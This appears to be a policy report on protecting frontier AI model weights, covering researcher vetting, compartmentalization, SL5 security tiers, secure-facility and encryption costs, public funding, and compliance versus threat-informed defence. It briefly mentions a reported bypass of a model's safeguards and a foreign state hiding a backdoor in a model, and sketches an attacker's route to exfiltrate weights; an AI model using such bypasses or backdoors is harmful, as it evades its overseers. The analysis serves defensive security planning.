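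Compartments limit what one disloyal employee can take. Suppose a foreign service has a one-in-a-thousand chance of recruiting any given employee in a year. If 1,000 employees can read the weights, its chance of recruiting at least one of them is 63 percent. If only 50 can, the chance falls to 5 percent, and if copying the weights takes two of those 50 working together, it falls to about 0.1 percent. The real risk is higher, because the service would concentrate on the 50, and a spy might trick an honest colleague into approving the copy. Compartments still help even when vetting is poor, because they reduce the number of people who have to be trustworthy.

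### How a frontier lab does research

Researchers at a typical lab keep most of their code in a shared repository, so someone working on one part of a model can reuse or correct a colleague's work on another. They report results in chat channels, documents and meetings that much of the company can follow. Some of the work is interactive. To find out why a model makes a mistake, a researcher loads it, runs a few lines of code, looks at the numbers inside the model, and decides what to try next. Many researchers come from abroad, and many want to publish, or at least to discuss their work at conferences.

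The argument that government security rules cannot work in a lab with an open research culture combines four claims: clearances take too long, many of the best researchers cannot get one, the law stops a lab from building its own equivalent, and compartmentalizing information slows research.

### Waiting for a clearance

Contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 for a Secret clearance, according to the latest figures from ClearanceJobs, a trade site. The Top Secret average included 20 days for paperwork, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the adjudicator's decision. A lab that hired 20 people a month into jobs requiring a Top Secret clearance would have about 160 of them waiting at any time.

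Other official figures look much better. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reports that investigations for the highest-risk jobs fell from 157 days to 60. That figure leaves out the adjudicator's decision and the slowest tenth of cases. All these counts are rough. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a post on a job board for cleared workers, says GAO found in December 2025 that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate.

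An eight-month wait is a problem for a lab that is hiring quickly, but the lab can plan around much of it. The council estimates that about 80 percent of the people agencies vet can start work before the final decision, although only about half the agencies supplied data and many of those jobs involve no classified information. A new researcher could also work on less sensitive projects while waiting. Most people wait only once, because the Defense Department now accepts an already vetted worker from another organization in about two days.

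### Researchers who cannot get one

Citizenship is a harder obstacle than the time a clearance takes. Under a 1995 executive order, only US citizens can normally hold a clearance, though agencies may give limited access to a non-citizen with a rare skill they need.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Such figures include naturalized citizens and Americans who studied overseas, so they do not measure how many researchers cannot get a clearance, though people often use them that way. The labs do not publish the share of their researchers who are not citizens. It is probably large, and a rule that excluded them all would do great harm, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

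On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign national could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. Two weeks later the department let those employees use the models again, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

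The government gave the order in a letter it did not publish, so the reasons for it are known mostly second-hand (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). Most accounts trace it to a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, which has nothing to do with Anthropic's staff. Still, the order showed that a lab can lose part of its research team overnight. No public account seems to measure how those two weeks affected Anthropic's research.

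### What the law lets a lab ask

A lab might instead run its own clearance system, but it could not copy the government's citizenship rule. Federal immigration law forbids most employers to prefer citizens over refugees, people granted asylum and recent green-card holders, and civil rights law forbids discrimination by national origin. Both allow such restrictions when a statute or executive order requires them, and immigration law also allows them when a government contract does. A lab acting purely on its own initiative would not qualify for these exceptions. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for turning away refugees and people with asylum, a practice the company had defended by citing export rules. The department dropped the case in 2025, but the law has not changed.

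Under export rules, an employer that shows controlled technology to a foreign national in its own office is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule does not cover green-card holders or refugees. According to Just Security, defense contractors and chipmakers have complied for decades by writing technology control plans, which set out who may see what and under which safeguards. A lab could do the same, but its plan would have to cover model outputs as well as stored files, since an unreleased model might produce controlled information when an employee asks for it. The lab would therefore log employees' prompts and the model's responses.

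State law limits background checks. In California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, an employer that hires an investigator must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not give a suspected agent its counterintelligence assessment.

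The government could avoid part of this problem by doing the sensitive checks itself and giving the lab only a recommendation. The June 2026 national security memorandum points in that direction. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, the memorandum offers willing companies help that includes personnel vetting, and gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to arrange it. That period ended at the start of October 2026.

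The legal claim is right about private systems that screen people by citizenship, but not about those that screen by conduct. A lab may ask about foreign contacts, travel, debts and outside income, as long as it asks everyone in the same role.

### Whether compartments slow research

The claim that clearances and need-to-know rules hold back research is the most widely believed in this report and has the least data behind it. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict personnel security can slow research, create single points of failure and put off talented people, but they do not measure these effects. The best measurements are of secrecy toward outsiders. The economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 US patent applications that the government kept secret during the Second World War, and found that secrecy reduced and delayed later inventions that built on them. The secrecy also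 seems to have kept the technology out of public view, as intended.

The Manhattan Project is the classic test of compartmentalization inside a research project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" in his 1962 memoir, and most of the project's workers knew only their own task. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, the physicists refused to work this way, and the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, took their side. *Critical Assembly* (1993), the laboratory's technical history by Lillian Hoddeson and three co-authors, describes the compromise. Scientists could talk freely inside the fence, including at a regular colloquium on the whole project, and in return they accepted isolation, censored mail and limits on travel. Edward Condon, the associate director, resigned after about six weeks, citing the security rules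 as a main reason.

Free discussion probably helped Los Alamos in 1944, when the laboratory learned that its simpler bomb design would not work with plutonium and reorganized within weeks around a much harder one. Specialists in several fields already knew each other's problems. Richard Feynman, who led a group doing calculations there, said his team of young soldiers solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for, then nine in three months after he got permission to tell them. They also improved their methods in that period, so secrecy does not explain the whole ninefold difference, and the figures come from Feynman's own account decades later.

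The openness weakened security. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed British vetting, took part in these discussions and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. At least two other people at the laboratory also spied for the Soviets. Stricter compartments would have only partly limited what Fuchs could reveal, because he worked on the hardest piece of the design and needed to know about it.

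Los Alamos is evidence that secrecy and fast research can coexist. It combined strict security against outsiders with few internal barriers to sharing information, which is close to the arrangement some people want for AI. The conditions were unusual, though. The staff lived behind a fence during a war, while AI researchers who dislike the rules can quickly move to a competitor.

### Five tiers and a ban on interactive coding

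The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assigns every job in the lab a sensitivity level. Under the standard, everyone fills in a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire, and the lab checks the answers against sources it can lawfully use.

| Tier | Extra vetting | Obligations on the employee |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | None beyond the basic checks | Standard confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
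| SenL-3 | Not specified in the draft | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and references | Notice of travel, joint approval of sensitive operations |
| SenL-5 (weight custodians) | The same interviews, with the closest monitoring | Special handling rules, restrictions after leaving the lab |

The lab repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian.

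Rules about work follow the same gradient. Inside a weight enclave, where only tested and signed code may run, the task force forbids interactive coding, so researchers have to write code elsewhere and wait for it to be tested and signed. If that takes an hour, a researcher who chooses each experiment based on the last one's results can run about eight in a working day, while an interactive session might allow dozens. Batching experiments or practicing on a smaller, less sensitive model would make up some of the difference, but not for behavior that appears only in the largest models.

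On the part of the isolated network outside the enclave, researchers can run code that has not had full human review, provided it stays in a confined environment with few privileges. This suits the automated research for which the task force designed the network, since AI agents do not need informal conversation with colleagues. This part of the design may therefore suit labs better as they automate more of their research.

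The task force does not resolve one problem with the tiers. Only SenL-5 staff may go unescorted into the secure areas that hold all the isolated network's computers, so 200 researchers who use the network every day would each need either the vetting designed for weight custodians or an escort. Vetting most of them to SenL-5 would mean the top tier was no longer small, while escorting them would take a large staff. The draft could clear many people for the room without giving them all access to the weights, but it would have to separate the two permissions more clearly.

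The task force doubts that private vetting can stop a top-priority state operation and lists this among its main open questions. It suggests that labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or a new law. It has also not decided how to vet people who are not US citizens, or whether a lab can lawfully monitor its staff closely enough in California and Illinois. Requiring two people for sensitive operations is partly meant to compensate for the limits of private vetting.

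Others would vary the burden similarly. Just Security suggests checks against government lists for most staff, a review of foreign ties for those who use unreleased models or run weapons-related tests, and the deepest scrutiny for the few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards. Gekker and colleagues propose extending real clearances to sensitive roles or borrowing only some components, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence. The experts they consulted ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not include them in their top ten priorities.

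### Ideas are harder to guard than weights

Clearances and need-to-know rules work best on things a lab can lock up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect algorithmic insights, their term for the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. A rival who learned a few years' worth of these techniques would save a great deal of money.

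An insight can fit in one sentence, so a bandwidth cap won't stop it from leaking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an insight could leak. The experts they consulted rated recruitment, careless talk and other human routes as highly feasible even for weak attackers. An employee can accidentally give an idea away at a dinner or in a conference talk.

One proposal divides information, staff and systems more finely at each of five insight security levels. The first two are ordinary good practice and cost little. The third adds formal data classification, an insider threat program and segmented networks. According to the proposal, a company could adopt this level and remain recognizably a company. The fourth and fifth add isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The proposal predicts that these two levels would change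 how a lab works more than equivalent protection for weights would, because they restrict conversation and daily work.

A lab can protect its weights and its research insights at different security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that holds its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second. This weakens the argument that clearances and open research cannot mix, since a few dozen custodians could work under near-government rules while several hundred researchers kept discussing their work openly. But it leaves the insights exposed, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much a rival would gain from them.

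### The case for a lockdown and the case for openness

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that better algorithms would contribute about as much to AI progress as bigger computers, and that the labs were doing little to protect their algorithms from China. He wanted strict vetting, work in secure rooms, isolated data centers and eventually the government's help. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months without such changes. That period ended in June 2026. A former Google engineer has been convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, but the public record can neither confirm nor refute the prediction, because successful spying is seldom noticed.

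Aschenbrenner accepted that security might slow a lab by about 10 percent, but argued that the country would still be better off if every lab accepted the slowdown. A simple model shows when this is true. Suppose a lab's ideas triple its efficiency every year, and a rival does no research of its own but learns each idea six months late. The lab is then 1.7 times as efficient as the rival. If compartments doubled the delay to a year and slowed the lab by 10 percent, it would be 2.7 times as efficient. In general, a lab slowed by 10 percent keeps its lead if its secrets last at least 11 percent longer, while a lab slowed to half speed needs them to last at least twice as long.

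By this measure, even mediocre compartments are worth a small slowdown. But the model counts only the gap between the lab and its rival, and it assumes the rival depends entirely on leaks. A rival with good researchers of its own would keep making progress while the lab slowed down.

In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences considered whether to restrict university research that might help the Soviet Union, and preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy. President Reagan made this national policy in 1985. His directive, still cited today, keeps the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" and makes classification the means of control where national security requires control. It covers federally funded research that scientists would ordinarily publish, and excludes proprietary work. It therefore doesn't cover a lab's unpublished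 training methods, and keeping them secret doesn't violate its spirit.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta applied a similar argument to weights in 2024. He wrote that rival states are good at espionage and would probably steal closed models anyway, so keeping models closed mainly deprives startups, universities and small firms of access. The White House's 2025 AI plan also encouraged American companies to release open models. The argument is strong for models that are no longer far ahead of what anyone can download. It is weaker for the most capable unreleased models, because it depends on security failing, which better vetting and compartments are meant to prevent. A lab can also publish an older model while guarding the next.

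The case for openness is strongest when it concerns people. Just Security argues that China actively recruits top researchers and that treating every foreigner as a suspect would drive some of them away. Losing the people who have the ideas would harm a country more than securing the ideas would help it.

### What labs have changed since 2025

The labs have moved toward compartments without adopting clearances. Anthropic says the ASL-3 safeguards it activated in May 2025 included more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights. But its policy left out of scope the insiders on whom clearance rules concentrate, those who already had access to systems that process the weights or could request it.

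The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its rules that summer. Under a practice known as "tenting", only employees admitted to a project could discuss it in shared offices. The company also kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection and required fingerprint scans to enter parts of its offices. In April that year, the newspaper had reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

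The companies adopted these measures themselves, and in most cases outsiders know of them only through press reports or the company's own account. A six-month embargo protects a commercial lead as much as a national one, so competition alone may bring the labs to the second or third insight level. Competition gives them much less reason to go further, because stricter rules would start to drive researchers away.

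## What the protections cost and who pays

Unlike a federal agency, a lab pays for security from its own revenue or its investors' money, and its rivals may choose to spend less. Authorization paperwork is cheap by a lab's standards. Secure construction and encryption that slows a cluster cost far more, and finished data centers that stand idle cost the most.

### Paperwork and assessment

Eight cloud providers estimated for GAO that seeking FedRAMP authorization cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million. Agencies mostly spent between $69,000 and $400,000 each time they sponsored a provider. The providers' estimates vary partly because they counted different things. One counted only its outside assessor and reported about $367,000, while a small business that also counted staff, contractors and infrastructure upgrades reported $3 million. Three other companies had no cost data. GAO asked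 the White House budget office to make agencies track these costs and now lists that recommendation as implemented.

The only detailed breakdown of FedRAMP authorization costs is ten years old. Federal Times' *Average FedRAMP authorization costs $2.25M* (2016) reports that providers that went through the program's former joint board spent an average of $1.1 million on engineering, $500,000 on outside assessors, $400,000 on documentation and $250,000 on reviews and required updates. Monitoring cost another $1 million a year. If those proportions still hold, eliminating all the documents would save less than a fifth of the initial cost, while about half of that cost goes into changing the product.

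### Secure rooms and shielding

A SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) is a room accredited for the government's most sensitive intelligence. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm Plante Moran, estimates that large SCIFs cost around $500 per square foot and that smaller or more complex ones often exceed $1,000. Only US citizens may work on the construction, which limits the choice of contractors. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a similar range, $350 to $1,000, but predicts that revised rules will require more protection against signal leaks.

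The Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) estimates the extra cost of a SCIF by adding multiples of the price of an ordinary office building for the room's size, the level of threat, shielding and location. Its worked example is a 7,500-square-foot SCIF inside a brigade headquarters, where ordinary space of that size would cost $252.40 per square foot. Construction adds 0.8 times that price, and security staff to guard and watch the builders add another 0.9 times. The extra comes to about $3.2 million, more than half of it for security staff.

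The room in that example needs only soundproofing. If it also needed electromagnetic shielding, the construction multiple would rise from 0.8 to 1.5 and the security multiple from 0.9 to 1.0, bringing the total to $4.7 million. Shielding would add about $1.5 million, or roughly $200 per square foot in 2012 prices.

An AI data center is far larger. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by Epoch AI, which tracks these sites through satellite images and permits, estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. About $30 billion of that buys computing hardware, and the other $14 billion buys land, buildings, power equipment and cooling. If a one-gigawatt site had three million square feet of floor, building all of it at Plante Moran's rates would cost $1.5 billion to $3 billion, or 3 to 7 percent of the $44 billion.

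This estimate could be too high because it includes walls and floors that the lab would have built anyway. It could also be too low because it extrapolates from offices to halls where very large cables and cooling pipes run through the shielding. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would also put the systems that handle the most sensitive weights in shielded racks. Nobody seems to have published a price for shielding at this scale.

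### Encryption, staff and slower research

Epoch AI estimates in a separate cost model that owning and running a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $8.5 billion. Asad and Grunseid's tests of confidential computing found a performance loss of 10 to 13 percent when training on a single server. At that rate, the site would lose $850 million to $1.1 billion worth of computing a year, and over five years the loss would exceed the whole cost of secure construction. A site that only ran models for customers, with well-tuned software, would lose 1 to 3 percent, or $85 million to $255 million a year.

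Isolation also has a cost, because a lab that cannot link its sites may have to build one larger site instead of using two it already has. The cost depends on the lab's plans, so there is no general figure for it.

Little public data exists on security staffing at labs, but a rough calculation gives the scale. Keeping one person at a post around the clock takes about five employees. A site with 50 posts and two people at each would need about 500 employees. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost $100 million a year, a little over 1 percent of the site's annual cost.

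The cost of slower research is the least certain. If Aschenbrenner's guess of a 10 percent slowdown was right, a lab that used the whole site for research would waste about $850 million of computing a year, not counting salaries or revenue lost because models came out late. The eight-month wait for a clearance would add to this cost for any new researcher who had no other work in the meantime.

### What a month of delay costs

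Chips lose value even when idle. If accreditation delays the opening of a finished data center, dividing the purchase price by the useful life gives a simple estimate of the loss. A $40 billion site with a five-year useful life would lose about $670 million a month.

This simple version assumes the buildings wear out as fast as the chips. It also depends on a disputed number, the useful life of AI hardware. Fortune (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies write off their AI hardware over five or six years, and quotes a critic who thinks its real life is much shorter. Amazon reduced its estimate for some servers from six years to five in January 2025. *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025) quotes the company as blaming the faster pace of technology. Meta lengthened its estimate that year, according to the National Law Review. The same article reports that the investor Michael Burry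 believes companies replace the hardware after two or three years, while Nvidia, which benefits if buyers expect its chips to last, defends an estimate of four to six.

The relevant period is how long the hardware earns more than it costs, which can differ from the period used in a company's accounts. The table uses Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion and assumes that everything except the computing hardware lasts 15 years.

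| Useful life of the computing hardware | Value lost per month | Value lost in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $910 million | $5.5 billion |
| 5 years | $580 million | $3.5 billion |
| 6 years | $490 million | $3.0 billion |

Assuming a five-year life, one month of delay costs over 150 times as much as the most expensive FedRAMP authorization in GAO's sample. The monthly figure from Epoch AI's annual cost model is somewhat higher, at about $710 million, because it includes financing and running costs, though an idle site would avoid some of those, such as most of its electricity bill. The true loss in the first months could be even higher, since new chips earn the most while they are ahead of everyone else's.

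A lab can avoid much of this loss by planning. If officials approve the building before the servers arrive, only the $14 billion of land, buildings and equipment sits idle, at a cost of about $80 million a month. Some checks, such as measuring the signals that machines give off, need the machines in place. But large sites open in stages, so inspectors could check each building as it is finished. Microsoft's Fairwater, for example, was due to open its first phase in March 2026 and the rest by September 2027. A lab could also run less sensitive work on the new machines during the review. The loss is greatest when a lab finishes a site before asking for approval, which is a strong reason to involve the accrediting officials at the design stage.

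### Whether a lab has reason enough to pay

A company pays for protection when it expects to save more than it spends. Suppose extra security costs a lab $1 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the lab $5 billion, the protection saves it $500 million a year on average, so the lab declines. But if the theft would also cost everyone else $20 billion, through cyberattacks for instance, the protection is worth $2.5 billion a year to society. In general, if protection costs *c* a year and lowers the yearly probability of theft by *d*, and a theft would cost the lab *L* and others *S*, the lab pays if *dL* > *c*, while society benefits if *d*(*L* + *S*) > *c*. The lab therefore spends too little when *c* is between *dL* and *d*(*L* + *S*).

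An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes a national sprint toward SL5 and argues that labs have little commercial reason to prevent some security failures. For example, a foreign state could hide a backdoor in a model for use in a future war without affecting the company's profits in peacetime. The essay adds that a lab that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that do not. Two labs might therefore both prefer that each pay for security, yet neither would want to pay alone.

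The opposing view is that weights are a lab's main asset, so the lab has good reason to guard them. IFP concedes that labs have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, and Gekker and colleagues say that weights could be worth billions. In the example above, the lab would pay for the protection on its own if a theft would cost it more than $10 billion. A lab whose revenue depends on a few leading models could lose that much.

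A lab whose model is stolen still has the model and can go on selling it. It loses the business the thief takes and suffers damage to its reputation. A competitor or criminal who sold the model could take a lot of business. An intelligence service that quietly used it to break into foreign networks might take none, and the lab might never learn of the theft. A model's commercial value also fades within months as better ones appear. A lab therefore has good commercial reason to stop the attackers at SL3 but much less to stop those at SL5, where protection costs most and most of the harm falls on other people.

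The labs' actions so far fit this pattern. They added controls in 2025 without any law requiring them, and security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 Task Force's work, though contributing staff time costs far less than building a secure site. IFP also points to the labs' published commitments. When IFP wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete measures for comparable models. Such commitments are weak evidence of what a company does in private, and the labs have revised theirs often.

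The race argument is also weaker at the lower levels. Logging, two-person approval and limits on outbound traffic slow a lab very little, so a rival gains little by skipping them. Some customers may also prefer a supplier that protects its models. A lab that adopted SL5 alone would lose a tenth of its training capacity and all interactive coding near the weights, which would put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

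### Proposals for public money

Gekker and colleagues estimate that labs could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need active government support. The SL5 Task Force is more optimistic and aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, with labs able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. To keep that option open, somebody has to pay for secure buildings and suitable chips years ahead, because neither can be added at short notice. A lab would lose performance and do research more slowly only if it switched.

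IFP wants the government to pay for much of this option. Under its plan, the White House would coordinate two to three years of work on hardware, software, staff vetting and facilities. Government research agencies would pay for tools that harden AI software and chips, and intelligence agencies would attack the labs' systems every quarter to find weaknesses. The government would first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, then build small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones, and then build full-scale facilities at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these sites and run them with private partners, as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories.

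At Epoch AI's prices, one gigawatt of servers and their buildings costs $44 billion, and Fairwater alone should cost more than $100 billion. Tens of billions would therefore pay for one large site, or for the security features of many sites where the labs bought the chips themselves. IFP also wants the pilots to serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be dangerous after training. An empty shelter would lose value like any other idle data center, so IFP's plan to have the pilots run the government's own sensitive work in the meantime makes sense.

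Gekker and colleagues list cheaper tools, including tax breaks for security spending and government contracts reserved for labs with a verified security level. Rules that bind every lab would use no public money and would keep labs from gaining an advantage by spending less on security, though RAND's comparison of other industries suggests that such rules bring their own burdens. Some of Gekker's co-authors sell security services and would gain from more security spending. People who worked on RAND's 2024 report wrote the IFP essay, and RAND staff co-wrote Gekker's paper, so the two arguments for public money are not fully independent.

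One objection to subsidy is that it brings government control. A lab that trained its models at a government-owned site would need official permission for its staff to enter, and the government could threaten to withdraw access during a dispute. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from its classified-network agreements suggests that this risk is real. Gekker and colleagues propose independent audits, possibly through a joint board, so that neither side dominates. A board would help with ordinary disagreements but probably would not stop a president who invoked national security. Funding for research and shared tools carries less of this risk, because a lab can use a better chip or safer software without moving its models.

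Another objection is that public money would favor large firms. Only a handful of companies train models valuable enough to need SL5, and they could use a subsidy to get further ahead. But making labs pay for their own security also favors large firms, since a fixed cost of a billion dollars hurts a small lab more than a large one. A shared facility that any qualified lab could rent would spread that cost, as long as the government did not reserve most of the space for the largest tenants.

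Public funding could also pay labs for what they would have done anyway. Gekker and colleagues suggest that companies should not bear a disproportionate share of the cost of measures that mainly protect national security. Applied strictly, this principle would have labs pay for protection up to about SL4 and the public pay for the rest. Any such arrangement would have to account for how long each asset lasts. Government partnerships with industry often run for more than 20 years, which suits a shielded building but would outlast several generations of the chips inside it.

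## Compliance-based and threat-informed security

Compliance-based security measures whether a system meets a fixed list of requirements, while threat-informed security measures whether it would stop particular attackers using methods that defenders know of or expect. A cluster can meet every requirement and still be vulnerable to those attackers, or stop them without meeting every requirement.

### The two procedures

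Compliance-based security follows the procedure in NIST's framework, which starts from the harm a breach would cause and derives a baseline of security controls for an assessor to check. An agency can derive this baseline without identifying an attacker, although it may consider attackers when adjusting it.

The threat-informed procedure starts from the attacker. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *What is Threat-Informed Defense?* describes it as systematically using detailed knowledge of attackers' methods to improve defenses. The center belongs to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. For a lab that wants to protect its weights, the procedure would go roughly as follows.

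1. Choose the attackers, based on who targets the industry and region. A lab might choose the state hacking groups that RAND's SL4 is meant to stop.
2. List the methods those attackers use.
3. Ask which of the lab's defenses would break each method, and rank the gaps by how likely and how damaging an attack would be.
4. Close the worst gaps, then attack the system to see whether the defenses work.
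5. Start again when the system, the security tools or the attackers change.

For the second step, defenders usually turn to MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' reported behavior with advice on how to detect and block it. The catalogue describes methods, such as stealing an administrator's password from memory, because attackers find these harder to change than an internet address or a file name, which they can replace in minutes. MITRE's companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems. RAND drew on both but wrote its own list of 38 methods to focus on the theft of weights. It included a method if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts knew of real cases that were not public.

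Two other sources come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian government networks. Its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists software flaws that attackers have actually used. CISA also runs red teams, groups of friendly hackers who attack an organization as a real adversary would and watch how well its staff detect and respond to the attack.

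### Two clusters, judged both ways

Two hypothetical clusters each hold a one-terabyte model. Cluster A meets every control in its baseline, and two people must approve any access to its main weight storage. But every night a script copies the latest checkpoint to a debugging server, where engineers trace faults in the training run. The lab classifies that server as a backup system, so it encrypts the disks, logs every login and tests that it can restore the files. The hardware supplier has an approved support account on the server and connects through a monitored gateway at up to 100 megabits per second.

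The assessor checks the backups, the logins, the gateway and the supplier's contract, and finds them all in order. A strict assessor might object that the supplier's account can read checkpoints, but probably only if the lab had listed checkpoints as sensitive.

Cluster B fails five controls. Its access policy is overdue for review, some training records are missing, nobody has tested the flood recovery plan, a system diagram is out of date, and one contract lacks a required clause. But its engineers debug inside the weight enclave, so no checkpoint leaves it. The supplier can connect only when an engineer opens a session and watches, and hardware limits all outbound traffic to one megabit per second.

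A state hacking group that wanted the weights might break into the supplier and work from there.

| Attacker's step | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the supplier's support account | Possible | Possible |
| Log in to the cluster | At any time | Only while an engineer watches |
| Find a checkpoint | On the debugging server | None outside the enclave |
| Send out one terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |

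An assessor would rank cluster A first, but anyone worried about this attacker would choose cluster B. RAND's list includes cluster A's weakness, which it describes as additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. RAND warns that such a copy can expose the weights even if the rest of the security is comprehensive, and that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in defenses against another.

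If a thief can try several independent routes with chances of success p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With nine routes at 1 percent and one at 50 percent, that chance is 54 percent. Halving the risk on all nine small routes lowers it only to 52 percent, while reducing the large one to 1 percent lowers it to below 10 percent. An audit score gives every requirement a similar weight, so a lab could improve its score a great deal by working on the nine small routes.

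Cluster B's failures are harmless only because of their details. If the out-of-date diagram omitted a forgotten server, or the missing records concerned the accounts of people who had left, an attacker could use them. Somebody has to check what an intruder could do with each failed control.

### Problems that remain under full compliance

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for gaps of this kind by reading three standards line by line: the IRS's rules for agencies that hold federal tax data, the payment card industry's standard (PCI DSS), and one of the security standards for the North American electric grid (NERC CIP 007-6). They assumed that an organization followed every rule exactly and did nothing else, and asked what could still go wrong.

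Six researchers, with an average of 14 years of security experience, read the standards. At least three of them read each standard independently before comparing notes, and the team discarded any problem they could not all agree on. They then showed 49 of their 148 findings to four experts who worked with the standards. An expert could confirm a problem from experience, call it plausible elsewhere, or reject it.

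| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Rated high or extremely high risk | Shown to experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS tax data | 309 | 81 | 15 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 8 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid | 79 | 21 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 28 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The experts confirmed 36 of the 49 findings they reviewed, but that rate should not be applied to all 148 because the researchers deliberately gave them the most serious ones. Nearly all the confirmations also come from the first two standards. The grid expert, who had helped write the grid's standards, confirmed one problem in nine and pointed out that companion documents cover some of the gaps. But the experts worked in compliance and found it hard to ignore their own organizations' extra defenses, so Stevens and colleagues regard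 the confirmations as a lower bound. The study does not measure how often attackers used the weaknesses it identifies in the rules.

Some of the problems would matter in an AI cluster. The IRS rules did not require staff to check that a backup was intact before restoring it, and a lab with a similar rule could restart a training run from a checkpoint that an intruder had altered. The card standard applied extra checks only to companies that had installed automated monitoring, so a company could avoid the checks by not installing it. It also covered only the part of the network that held card data and left neighboring parts unprotected. The next version fixed that last gap after Stevens and colleagues reported it.

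About half the problems found in the IRS's rules were in the technical chapter, which the IRS had copied from older versions of NIST's control catalogue. NIST had already revised the catalogue twice since then, so the findings do not apply directly to the current version. No comparable audit of the current catalogue seems to exist.

Most people who work under these standards doubt that the standards are enough. In *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) surveyed 40 security professionals in six essential sectors, such as health care and finance. Only ten thought compliance programs were sufficient even for baseline security, and 37 said their organizations had added measures of their own. The sample was small and came partly through personal contacts. The added measures were not necessarily based on a study of attackers, since organizations often adopted them after an incident,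 to save money or because an executive asked.

### A federal agency under simulated attack

In early 2023 CISA sent a red team against a large federal agency without warning its security staff. The agency was subject to the security rules that some people want to extend to AI labs. For about five months the team imitated a state attacker. It got in through an unpatched web server and, separately, through a phishing email. It found administrators' passwords in a file left by a former employee, reached the agency's most sensitive servers, and moved on into the networks of partner agencies. The agency's defenders did not detect the operation during those five months. Some of their tools had raised alerts, but nobody routinely read the alerts.

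Much of this is an argument for better compliance. The web server had been missing an available patch for three months, and two powerful accounts had kept the same passwords for more than eight years. NIST's catalogue covers both problems, and an agency that had really met the catalogue's controls would have closed several of the team's openings.

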